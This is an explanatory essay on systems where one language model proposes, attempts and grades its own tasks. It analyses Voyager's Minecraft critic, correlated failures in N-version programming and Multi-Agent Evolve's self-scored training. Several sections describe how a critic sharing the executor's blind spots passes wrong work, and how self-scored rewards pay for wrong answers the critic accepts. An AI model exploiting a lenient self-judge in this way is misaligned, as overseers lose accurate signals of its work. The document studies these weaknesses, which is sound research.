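# Shared blind spots when one model proposes, performs and grades its own tasks

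## The three roles and how their errors can be linked

Some AI systems use one large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt) to invent a task, attempt it, and judge whether the attempt succeeded. If the model judges that the attempt succeeded, the system keeps the result. An agent may store the program it has just written for later use, and a training procedure may adjust the model to produce more work of the same kind. Nobody has to write the tasks or look at the answers. The worry is that a model which lacks some piece of knowledge lacks it in all three roles, so it does the task wrongly, passes the result, and then builds on it.

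### Proposer, executor, critic

The *proposer* invents the task, the *executor* attempts it, and the *critic* decides whether the attempt succeeded. Some published systems call the proposer a "curriculum" or "challenger", the executor a "solver", "actor" or "generator", and the critic a "judge" or "verifier". A role is often only a prompt rather than a separate program. The model receives one set of instructions for inventing a task and another for judging one, sometimes within a single conversation. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and if one model fills every role, those weights are the same whichever prompt it gets.

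A critic can pass work that is wrong (a *false acceptance*) or fail work that is right (a *false rejection*). A false rejection usually leads to a retry or a lost task. A false acceptance does more damage in a system that keeps what it accepts. Some agents, for example, store programs or instructions they have judged successful in a *skill library* for reuse, and a wrong program in the library can become a component of later ones.

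The main reason to give all three roles to one model is to reduce the human work of labelling. Ordinary training and testing need tasks with known answers, and people have to write both. Even where a program could check the answer, somebody has to write that program for each new kind of task. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in which the language model GPT-4 sets, attempts and checks its own tasks in the game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues used a model as critic to avoid hand-coding a success check for every task the proposer might propose. A model can also generate new tasks indefinitely and fit each one to what the agent already has and can do.

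Not all systems that teach themselves have this problem. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself, but the rules of Go determine who won. In the mathematical preprint *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) attributes the gap between such programs and self-improving language models to the lack of a similarly noiseless verdict in open-ended work. An *outside check* is a verdict that comes from something other than a model's opinion. It can come from the result of running a program, a proof checker or a human label.

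Self-grading is also used well beyond games. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models carry out, and its own models made the ratings. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and found no measured area at AL5. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude catalogued about 15,000 tasks for the index.

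This is only a partial case of the three-role arrangement. Claude does much of the work and rates it, but it rates who led the work, not whether the work was right. A mistaken rating distorts a published statistic but does not put a broken program into a library. Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company named using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk for such measurements.

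### How much wrong work gets through

Suppose the executor gets a fraction *a* of its tasks right. The critic accepts right work at a rate *t* and wrong work at a rate *f*. Of all attempts, a share *a·t* is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *a*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The fraction of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

$$F = \frac{(1-a)f}{a\,t + (1-a)f}$$

With 1,000 tasks, *a* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.9, the executor gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and the critic accepts 540 of the right results. If *f* = 0.1, the critic also accepts 40 of the wrong ones, so 40 of the 580 accepted results, or 6.9%, are wrong. If *f* = 0.5, it accepts 200 of the wrong ones, so 200 of the 740 accepted results, or 27%, are wrong. The executor's accuracy and the rate at which the critic accepts right results are the same in both cases.

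The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{f}{t}$$

The critic affects the proportion of errors in the library only through the ratio *f*/*t*. If it accepts right and wrong work at the same rate, 40% of the accepted work in this example is wrong, the same as with no critic. A stricter critic doesn't help either if *f* and *t* fall by the same factor. When both are halved, the library grows half as fast and contains the same proportion of errors.

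The share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on how often the executor errs, so the same critic can be adequate on easy tasks and nearly useless on hard ones. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, 5.8% of accepted work is wrong if the executor is right 90% of the time, and 56% is wrong if it is right 30% of the time. If the executor cannot do a task at all, everything the critic accepts is wrong, and retries make a false acceptance more likely. With up to four attempts and independent verdicts, the probability that the critic accepts a wrong answer on such a task is 34% if *f* = 0.1 and 94% if *f* = 0.5.

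The rate *f* at which the critic accepts wrong work depends on which executor produced that work. A critic might catch nine in ten mistakes that somebody else planted in a test set but only half of the mistakes made by a model with the same gaps in knowledge, because catching those takes the knowledge that both models lack. A low false-acceptance rate on a standard benchmark is thus weak evidence that *f* is low in a loop where one model judges its own work.

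Chojecki makes a version of this point in terms of dynamical systems. When the verifier is much like the generator, the noise in verification matches the noise in generation, and self-correction typically fails to produce lasting improvement. He calls this the "Hallucination Barrier". The inequality behind it is only a sufficient condition for improvement, so a loop that violates it could still improve. One has to measure how similar the executor's and critic's mistakes are.

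### Independent programmers, common mistakes

Two roles have a *shared error* when both are wrong on the same task more often than independent errors would predict. If each role errs on 10% of tasks, independent errors would coincide on 1% of them, so a rate well above that needs an explanation. When one model fills both roles, its shared weights are an obvious possible cause, but software engineers found the same pattern decades ago in programs written by people who had no contact with one another.

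In *N*-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already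 been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

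Failures overlapped even between programs written at different universities, by students who had not sat through the same lectures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so the overlap expected by chance was less than one input.

Some of the shared faults arose because programmers lacked the same piece of knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

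They offered several possible explanations. Parts of the problem may simply be harder than others for everyone. Compilers and testing may also remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions. A flawed specification could mislead every programmer, although they thought this unlikely because theirs had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

In self-graded work, the critic is a filter, much like the 200 acceptance tests. If it is good at catching slips but bad at catching misconceptions it shares with the executor, the accepted work will contain fewer errors than the raw output, but a larger proportion of them will be shared. The specification is also a concern, perhaps a bigger one than it was in 1986, because no earlier experiment has debugged a task that the proposer has just invented, and both the executor and the critic take that task as given.

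The experiment has limits. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson left open whether the result would extend to other applications. Some proponents of *N*-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption that writing programs separately guarantees separate errors. The question is relevant again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of a program from one specification now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

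### Why difficulty alone links errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this can happen with no contact between the authors at all. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers, among everyone who might write the program, whose version fails on input *x*. Now pick two programmers at random. On any one input, both of their programs fail with probability θ(*x*)², because for that fixed input the two picks really are independent. Averaging over inputs gives

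$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared mean is the joint failure rate we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that actually occurs is equally hard. Two programs drawn from the same population therefore fail together at least as often as independence implies, and in practice more often.

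Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks have a 10% failure rate across programs and the other half have a 70% rate. The mean failure rate is 40%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 16% of tasks. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the easy tasks and 49% of the hard ones, which averages to 25%. The nine-point difference is the variance of the failure rate across tasks. Once one program has failed, the chance that another fails on the same task is 62.5%, because the first failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one.

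Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether a majority vote among several versions always beats a single version. In this example it doesn't. Three programs voting would fail on 2.8% of the easy tasks and 78.4% of the hard ones, or 40.6% overall, slightly worse than one program alone. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on 35.2% of tasks.

A critic is not quite a second program, so the result needs some translation. Suppose the critic judges by solving the task itself and comparing answers. It then passes wrong work only if it is wrong too *and* lands on the same wrong answer, so for this sort of critic the joint failure rate is a ceiling on accepted errors. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are bound to agree; on a question with many possible answers they often won't. For critics in general, write *e*(*x*) for the executor's chance of error on a task and *m*(*x*) for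 the critic's chance of missing that error. If the two go wrong independently on any fixed task, then

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = E[e]\,E[m] + \operatorname{Cov}(e,m)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the first program is paired with one that fails on 70% of the tasks in the easy half and 10% of those in the hard half, each program still fails 40% of the time, but both fail on only 7% of tasks, well below the 16% that independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee, extended their model to versions written by different methods and showed that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. A critic that is weak in different places from the model it checks can therefore be more useful than one that is better on average.

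### Tasks the proposer leaves out

In a self-graded loop, the model also proposes the tasks, which can make the results misleading even if the critic never makes a mistake.

A model that understands 80% of the tasks it might be given, and succeeds on 90% of those and none of the rest, has an overall success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the same model chooses the tasks, those it doesn't understand will tend to be rare, because it can hardly propose a problem that depends on a rule absent from its training. If they make up 5% of its proposals, its measured success rate is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. Even if every grade is correct, this figure overstates the model's ability by 13.5 percentage points. Instructions can also bias the selection toward tasks the model can do. Voyager prompts its model to propose a next task that is "not too hard", which is sensible for an agent short of tools and skills but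 also steers it away from tasks it would fail.

The proposer also affects the quality of the accepted work, though in a less obvious direction. Suppose the critic accepts 90% of right work, 10% of wrong work on tasks the model understands, and 50% of wrong work on tasks it doesn't. With the natural mix of tasks, 14.3% of accepted work is wrong. The cautious proposer lowers this to 4.3%, while a proposer with the opposite leaning, which draws half its tasks from those the model doesn't understand, raises it to 38.6%.

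A cautious proposer keeps the skill library cleaner but hides the gap in the model's knowledge by avoiding tasks that would expose it. If the proposer is ambitious, the executor has to attempt tasks in that gap, where the critic grading them is weakest. An agent with a clean library and a high success rate may still fail every time on a fifth of the tasks people would want it to do. Only tasks from another source would reveal this.

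### Four sources of shared error

Errors can coincide for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, an agent's task might be to write a program that counts the working days between two dates for a firm's payroll. The agent gets the program wrong, and the critic passes it.

One possible reason the executor and critic share an error is *common difficulty*. People and programs of every kind make mistakes about whether to count both the start date and the end date, and the critic makes the same mistake as the executor. The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula represents this effect. A different model will probably have the same trouble, and the same model may well repeat the error on a second look. A few worked examples with known answers would expose the error immediately.

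The reason may instead be *shared knowledge*, which leaves all three roles with the same gaps. If the country has added a public holiday since the model's training data ended, the executor leaves the holiday out, the critic has no grounds to object, and the proposer will never set a task about it. This is an extreme case of the same arithmetic. If a model always fails where it lacks a fact and never fails elsewhere, θ is either 1 or 0, and two copies of the model fail together exactly as often as one copy fails alone. A *cross-family judge*, meaning a critic from a different model series, may know about the holiday. How much it helps depends on how far its gaps differ from the executor's. That overlap can be measured with a metric of model similarity that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built from the mistakes models have in common.

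A *shared conversation* can produce the same outcome even without a gap in knowledge. Suppose the executor wrote that it had compared the result with a calendar when it had not. A critic working in the same conversation sees that claim when it gives its verdict, but the same model in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains the work but not the exchange that produced it, does not. Eckhardt and Lee's model excludes this effect because it assumes that the two programs fail independently on any fixed task. Once one role reads what the other wrote, that assumption no longer holds either, and errors can be linked even when all tasks are equally hard.

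Finally, the error may come from *evidence that no role was shown*. The firm closes for one extra day each year, and the date is in a file that nobody gave to the model. A more capable critic, a critic from another company, or one in a new conversation would also miss the closure, since none of them has the file. The only fix is to supply the evidence, or to run the program against past payroll records and check whether the totals match.

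An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time and measuring whether false acceptances fall, but the changes tend to happen together. Using another company's model as the judge usually also means starting a new conversation, so either change might explain an improvement. If the new judge is also a stronger model, it may do better because the task is easier for it, rather than because it has knowledge the executor lacked.

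## Voyager: GPT-4 sets, attempts and checks its own Minecraft tasks

Wang and colleagues built Voyager in 2023, and later work on self-built skill libraries still refers to it. *SoK* (2026), an overview of reusable skills for language-model agents, calls it a canonical example. Minecraft suits an agent that proposes its own tasks because the game has no fixed goal. Players explore a world made of blocks and gather materials to make tools, which let them gather rarer materials. GPT-4 proposes the tasks, attempts them and checks the results. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so Voyager stores what it learns in a growing library of JavaScript programs.

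### One task from proposal to storage

Each cycle begins with a prompt that asks GPT-4 for a single task. The prompt describes the agent's surroundings and inventory and lists the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 must answer with a short phrase, such as an instruction to mine three logs or craft a pickaxe. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, then writes general advice on how to do the task. In a separate call, GPT-4 receives the task, the advice and the five most relevant programs in the library, and writes a new JavaScript function. Voyager runs the function through Mineflayer, a programming interface that controls a Minecraft character.

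While the function runs, the game sends progress messages, for example that the agent can't make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more iron ingots. The code interpreter reports errors, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Voyager then calls GPT-4 separately to act as the critic. The critic receives a description of the agent's state and returns its reasoning, a verdict and, if the attempt failed, advice on what to do differently.

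If the critic passes the attempt, Voyager stores the program, records the task as completed and asks for another task. Otherwise the executor rewrites the program using the messages, errors and advice. After four failed rounds, Voyager puts the task on the failed list and moves on, though the proposer can set it again later.

GPT-3.5 also writes a short description of every stored program, and Voyager uses these descriptions to find programs later. The right program was among the top five results in 96.5% of 309 retrieval tests. These tests did not measure whether the programs work.

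### The evidence the critic gets

The critic's prompt, which the paper prints in full, describes the state of the game after the program has run: the biome (the type of landscape), time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of any chests. The critic also gets the task and GPT-3.5's advice, but not the program, the game's messages, the error reports or the inventory from before the attempt. It gets no picture of the game either, because the version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues accepted only text.

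Voyager sends every request as a new conversation to save on the cost of long prompts. The critic therefore never receives the executor's plan or its claims about what it did, so errors have little chance of spreading through a shared conversation. However, both the executor and the critic receive GPT-3.5's advice, so a wrong tip could mislead them both.

The missing "before" inventory is a bigger weakness. In one worked example in the critic's prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. In another, a full hunger bar counts as proof that it has eaten. An agent that still carries rotten flesh from an earlier fight, or was never hungry, meets one of these conditions without doing anything. People wrote these rules, so a false acceptance that followed from them would not be evidence of gaps in GPT-4's knowledge.

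Mining tasks have the same problem. If the agent already has three logs, its inventory satisfies "Mine 3 wood logs" even if its program does nothing. The proposer is given the agent's inventory and presumably avoids most such tasks, but later developers did run into the ambiguity. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) extended Voyager with screenshots and a newer model, GPT-4o. They had to tell the proposer to state the total the agent should end up with, because of confusion over what it already had. *Odyssey* (2024), another Minecraft agent, gives its critic the earlier inventory and the game's messages, and instructs it to judge by the change.

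Wang and colleagues also fitted the tasks to what their critic could check. They instructed the proposer to avoid tasks that can't be verified from the player's status alone, such as placing, building, planting and trading. This is a deliberate version of the selection effect in which a proposer leaves out tasks that would expose a weakness. It probably reduces false acceptances, but a good record on Voyager's own tasks is therefore little evidence of how well the same critic would judge other tasks, such as building a wall.

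### What the 73% drop measures

Voyager collected an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations over three runs, for which the printed lists contain 58, 63 and 67 items. The preprint reports that this is 3.3 times as many as the best competing agent collected, while the abstract of Wang and colleagues' 2024 journal version gives 3.1. The critic can't inflate the count, because it is based on what the agent actually held in the game.

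When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items fell by 73%, which would leave about 17. Removing the game's messages or the error reports caused a smaller drop. The critic clearly helps Voyager, but the reason is less certain because removing it changed several things at once.

Removing the critic may have had its largest effect on how Voyager uses its iterations. Without a critic, the agent wrote four versions of the program for every task, including tasks it had finished on the first try. If each version counts as one iteration, 160 iterations allow only 40 tasks. With a critic, an easy task takes one iteration, so the agent could in principle get through up to 160. Even a critic that passed a lot of wrong work would save many of those wasted iterations. The executor also lost the critic's advice. A control that stopped each task after a random number of iterations, with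 the same average as the full system, would have shown how much of the drop came from wasted iterations and how much from losing correct verdicts.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, cites the 73% figure as a sign that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. That may well be true, but the experiment measured items collected, and nobody compared the programs in the two libraries. The false-acceptance rate *f* is the share of attempts that actually failed but that the critic passed. Wang and colleagues don't report it for the main system or for the variant in which GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and GPT-4 still judged them. Reporting both would have allowed a comparison between a model judging its own work and judging another's.

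The researchers' test of the library in a new world is better evidence of its quality. They emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a fresh map and set four tasks it had not seen, such as making a compass. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 iterations on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed 26 to 36. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that failed all 12 attempts on its own, succeeded in four with Voyager's library. A library full of broken programs is unlikely to have produced these improvements. But Voyager can work around a bad program by writing another, so the test could miss a modest share of faulty skills.

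### Mistakes in each role

Wang and colleagues admit to mistakes by all three roles, and the game exposes some of them better than others.

The proposer sometimes set tasks for items that don't exist in the game, such as a "copper sword" or a copper chestplate. No program can make a copper sword, so the crafting step fails and the critic finds no sword in the inventory. This keeps the failed program out of the library, but the agent wastes up to four rounds. The proposer's prompt then lists the task among failed tasks that are "too hard". Nothing in that list indicates that the item doesn't exist, so GPT-4 might propose it again when the agent has better tools.

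When carrying out tasks, GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn in Minecraft. It also called functions that Mineflayer and Voyager don't have. The game and the interpreter expose both mistakes. In one example in the paper, GPT-4 tries to make an acacia axe, gets an error that no such item exists, and makes a wooden axe instead.

The cobblestone case shows why a shared misconception need not lead to a false acceptance. Even if the critic also believed that cobblestone burns, it would still reject the attempt because the inventory contained no iron ingots. A false belief would lead this critic to accept bad work only if it were about how to read the final state, such as which items prove that something happened.

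The one critic error the paper names is of this sort. The critic did not always recognise string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. The game can't expose this mistake, because it had already put the string in the inventory and GPT-4 had to know what the string meant. The prompt explains the equivalent rule for zombies and rotten flesh, but that evidently wasn't always enough.

This was a false rejection, so it added some rounds and kept a working program out of the library. The paper gives no example of a false acceptance, but that is weak evidence that they were rare. A false rejection is much easier to spot because the agent keeps trying to do something it has already done, whereas after a false acceptance it goes on to the next task.

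### A stored program that needs a log to fetch a log

Wang and colleagues print five programs from Voyager's library. One of them, `craftWoodenPlanks`, should turn a log into planks of the matching wood, first mining a log if the agent has none. Reading the code suggests that it fails when the agent has no log.

The program searches the inventory for any of seven kinds of log and saves the name of the one it finds. If it finds none, it calls another skill to mine a log but doesn't search the inventory again, so the saved name stays empty. The program then uses that empty name to work out which planks to make.

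| Step in the program | Agent starts with an oak log | Agent starts with no log |
|---|---|---|
| Find a log in the inventory | `oak_log` | `undefined` |
| Mine a log if there is none | no action | the agent mines a log |
| Find the saved name in the list of logs | position 0 | −1, meaning "not in the list" |
| Take the plank name at that position | `oak_planks` | `undefined` |
| Craft the planks | four oak planks | crafting fails |

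If Voyager had tested the program without a log, the agent would have made no planks and the critic should have rejected the program. It most likely passed because the agent already had a log and the faulty branch never ran. The critic would then have been right that the agent had completed its task of making planks. The mistake was to treat one successful run as proof that the program was fit for reuse, because the critic's prompt does not cover reuse.

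The retry procedure could have helped the buggy program pass the check. Voyager doesn't reset the world between rounds, so a first attempt that started without a log would fail but leave a newly mined log in the inventory. The same program would then work in the next round. The paper doesn't record how the program entered the library, so this is only one possibility.

The executor's instructions told GPT-4 to write reusable functions, assume little about the inventory, and check for required items before using them. The critic can't enforce these instructions without seeing the code. Three of the other four printed programs also use items without checking that the agent has them: an iron pickaxe, a bucket, and the raw iron and coal for a furnace. We can't estimate a rate for the whole library from five hand-picked examples, but they suggest that Voyager often stored programs that depended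 on what the agent happened to be carrying.

The critic missed the planks bug because it lacked evidence, and the code suggests that GPT-4 did not have a blind spot for this kind of error. Another of the printed programs, `catchFiveFishSafely`, looks for a fishing rod, makes one if there is none, and then looks through the inventory again. GPT-4 could evidently write the step that is missing from the planks program. A GPT-4 critic that had read the program might have caught the omission, and a second run with an empty inventory would almost certainly have exposed it.

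A faulty skill can cause problems later, when a new program calls it in different circumstances. The game will usually produce an error, and the executor can try another approach. But Voyager's published procedure only adds programs to the library, with no step for retesting or removing old ones. MineDojo, which hosts the project's code, has published the learned libraries, so anyone could run each stored program from an empty inventory and count the failures. No published study seems to have done this or otherwise measured false acceptance in Voyager's library.

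### Human critics and later measurements

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the critic with people. Voyager couldn't see what it built, so people looked at its house and its Nether portal (a gateway to another region of the game) and told it what to correct. People also took over as proposer by dividing a building job into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager completed both structures. Wang and colleagues give no success rates for the demonstration. The human critics could see the game and GPT-4 could not, so the demonstration doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done as well with the same view.

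Smyth and Suglia came closer to measuring false acceptance in a Voyager-style agent. They gave the agent five structures to build, with ten attempts at each, and checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The critic passed 20 of the 50 attempts, and 18 of those had succeeded. So 10% of the accepted work was wrong, although with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. They report no false rejections. If there were none, the critic passed two of the 32 failed attempts, or about 6%.

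Both false acceptances were on the pyramid task, where the critic passed four attempts but only two were correct. The agent did even worse at building a portal, succeeding once in ten attempts, yet the critic passed no bad portals. A task can be hard to do and still easy to check. A working portal must be lit, which should be visible in a screenshot, but a pyramid has three tiers of exact sizes, and a single view may hide part of it. Smyth and Suglia note that the agent sometimes chose a poor viewpoint to inspect its work from.

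These figures don't apply to the original Voyager because Smyth and Suglia used a different model, gave the critic pictures, and set the tasks themselves. They also measured whether the structure was right, not whether the program that built it would work elsewhere, so a program with a bug like the one in `craftWoodenPlanks` would count as a success here too.

A critic that has to judge a plan without seeing the result can do far worse. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) tested GPT-4 as both planner and verifier on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The system revised each plan until the verifier passed it or 15 rounds were up. A conventional program then checked whether the final plan was valid. The verifier had passed 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Of the plans it accepted, 41%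 were wrong, hardly less than the 45% among all 100 final plans. The repeated attempts gave the verifier many chances to accept an invalid plan, so its false-acceptance rate for a single verdict may have been lower. Even so, Voyager's critic had a considerable advantage because it could see what the agent was holding after the program had run.

Some later systems have the model write the success test as well, so the test can also be wrong. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a model writes each skill's success condition as code and later revises skills already in the library, partly to correct any that it specified wrongly. In *OpenSkill* (2026), the model's tests disagreed with the real ones in 33 cases, and in 25 of these the model's test passed work that the real test failed.

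Voyager's benefit from its library has also been hard to reproduce elsewhere. *SoK* reports that on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 percentage points on average, and only one of five configurations improved. It attributes Voyager's better results to a constrained environment in which running the program verifies it. This explanation slightly overstates the game's role, because the game supplies the final state but GPT-4 still has to decide whether that state shows the task was completed. But it fits the errors that Wang and colleagues reported, most of which were noticed because an item was missing or a program crashed.

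## Multi-Agent Evolve: one set of weights trained on its own questions and verdicts

Voyager stored its mistakes as programs, which somebody could test and delete, but a system that trains on its own verdicts puts its mistakes into the model's weights, where they are much harder to find. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; preprint, version 3, 30 October 2025) describes such a system. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes questions, answers them and scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The questions cover mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and during training no program or person checks the answers.

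### One training step

The proposer writes a question from scratch or makes an existing one harder. The critic (the paper's "Judge") scores the question for clarity and solvability, and the system adds it to a pool if it scores at least 0.7 out of 1. To estimate how hard the question is, the executor (the "Solver") answers it five times and the critic scores each answer. The executor also practises on questions from the pool, and the critic scores those answers too.

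The critic's instructions require a score of 1 to 3 out of 10 for an answer with any factual, logical or arithmetic error and 4 to 7 for one with omissions. Only an entirely correct answer can get 8 or more. The critic sees the question and the proposed solution but has no reference answer. Because it works from a separate prompt, shared conversation is less of a concern here than shared knowledge.

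Let *q* be the question's quality score, *s* the score of an answer, *s̄* the mean score of the five sampled answers, and φ a mark for format. The format mark is 1 if the output contains exactly one correctly tagged question, answer or score, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{q + (1-\bar{s}) + \varphi}{3}, \qquad R_{\text{executor}} = \frac{s + \varphi}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = \varphi$$

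The critic is rewarded only for the format of its verdicts, so its reward favors neither accuracy nor leniency. It would get the full reward for writing a correctly tagged "9" under every answer. The update compares each reward with the average for that role, so once every verdict has the right format, the critic's rewards are all equal and it can't learn anything more from them.

Training the executor also changes the critic's judgment, because all three roles share the same weights. Training the executor to do algebra might make the critic better at checking algebra, but if the executor learns a false method, the critic may come to accept that method too.

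### How a wrong verdict pays

Chen, Wang and colleagues print a sample answer in which the model makes a mistake. The task is to find the fewest colours needed for a map of five regions if no two neighbours can match. The model applies the four colour theorem and uses four. But the theorem guarantees only that four colours are enough for any map. Three are enough for this one, because region 4 can share a colour with region 1, and region 5 with region 2.

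Suppose the critic makes the same mistake about the theorem and scores the wrong answer 0.9. With full marks for format, the executor's reward is 0.95. If all five sampled answers are wrong in this way and the question's quality score is 0.9, the proposer's reward is 0.67. Now suppose the executor correctly answers "three" and the critic, treating four as the right answer, scores it 0.2. The executor's reward falls to 0.60, and if all five samples are scored this way, the proposer's reward rises to 0.90.

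| What happened | Quality score | Mean answer score | Executor's reward | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, scored as right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Wrong answers, scored as wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers, scored as right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Right answers, scored as wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Unsolvable question that the critic thinks is sound | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
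| Unsolvable question that the critic recognises | 0.2 | 0.2 | none (filtered out) | 0.67 |

The executor earns more reward when the critic accepts a wrong answer. The proposer earns more when the critic rejects a right answer, because a question the executor can answer then looks difficult. Accepting wrong answers lowers the proposer's reward somewhat, since a question the executor keeps getting wrong then looks easy. The proposer's reward therefore favors questions whose right answers the critic rejects and slightly disfavors those whose wrong answers it accepts.

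Flawed questions also earn high rewards if the critic misses the flaw. Chen, Wang and colleagues anticipated that rewarding difficulty alone would encourage unsolvable questions, so they added the quality score and the filter. But the model that writes the questions also applies both. One of their printed examples of a high-scoring question asks which gargle would soothe a sore throat while removing bitterness and keeping a neutral pH. Two of the four options add baking soda to salt water at slightly different strengths, and the question gives no basis for choosing between them. Baking soda is also alkaline, so it moves salt water away from neutral. The critic's instructions call for a middling score when the wording is ambiguous.

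### Why training can survive a poor critic

These cases don't imply that the system must get worse. In a skill library, what matters is the ratio of *f* to *t*, the critic's acceptance rates for wrong and right work. Training depends on the difference between them. If the critic gives 0.9 to answers it accepts and 0.2 to those it rejects, then a right answer earns the executor on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.2)(t-f) = 0.35\,(t-f)$$

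more than a wrong one. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the advantage is 0.14. Such a critic would let many wrong programs into a library, yet in training it would still favour right answers on average. Mistaken verdicts that fall at random largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

Misconceptions don't cancel out. On questions about map colouring, a critic that misunderstands the theorem might have *t* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.9. Right answers then earn about 0.25 less than wrong ones, and every question on the topic makes the executor more likely to repeat the mistake. The average over many topics can still keep rising.

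### The benchmark results

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on 22 benchmarks with known answers. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, compared most of the answers with the correct ones, and a standard test library checked the code. The critic did not grade any of these answers, so a lenient critic could not inflate the scores.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
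| Base model, before training | 55.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 967 questions with answers | 53.87 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, starting from 16 questions the model wrote | 58.51 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, best setting (967 questions, no answers) | 59.87 |
| Best setting without proposer training | 57.90 |
| Best setting without executor training | 57.79 |
| Best setting without critic training | 57.24 |
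| Best setting without the question filter | 56.15 |
| Best setting without the format reward | 59.44 |

The results are fair evidence that self-grading works. The model improved by 3.18 points with almost no seed data and by 4.54 points in the best setting, where the proposer built half of its questions on existing ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 967 questions, with their correct answers, made the model slightly worse. Multi-Agent Evolve also beat Absolute Zero Reasoner, which learns from coding tasks that it checks by running Python. That comparison may favor Multi-Agent Evolve, because Chen, Wang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero Reasoner for 100 steps and list 300 for their own system. They report that their system kept improving for more than 250 steps, so a model that trains on its own verdicts doesn't necessarily collapse quickly.

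It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the critic's verdicts on answers. Without executor training, those verdicts did not reward answers but still helped set the proposer's reward. The model still gained 2.46 points over the base, more than half of the full gain.

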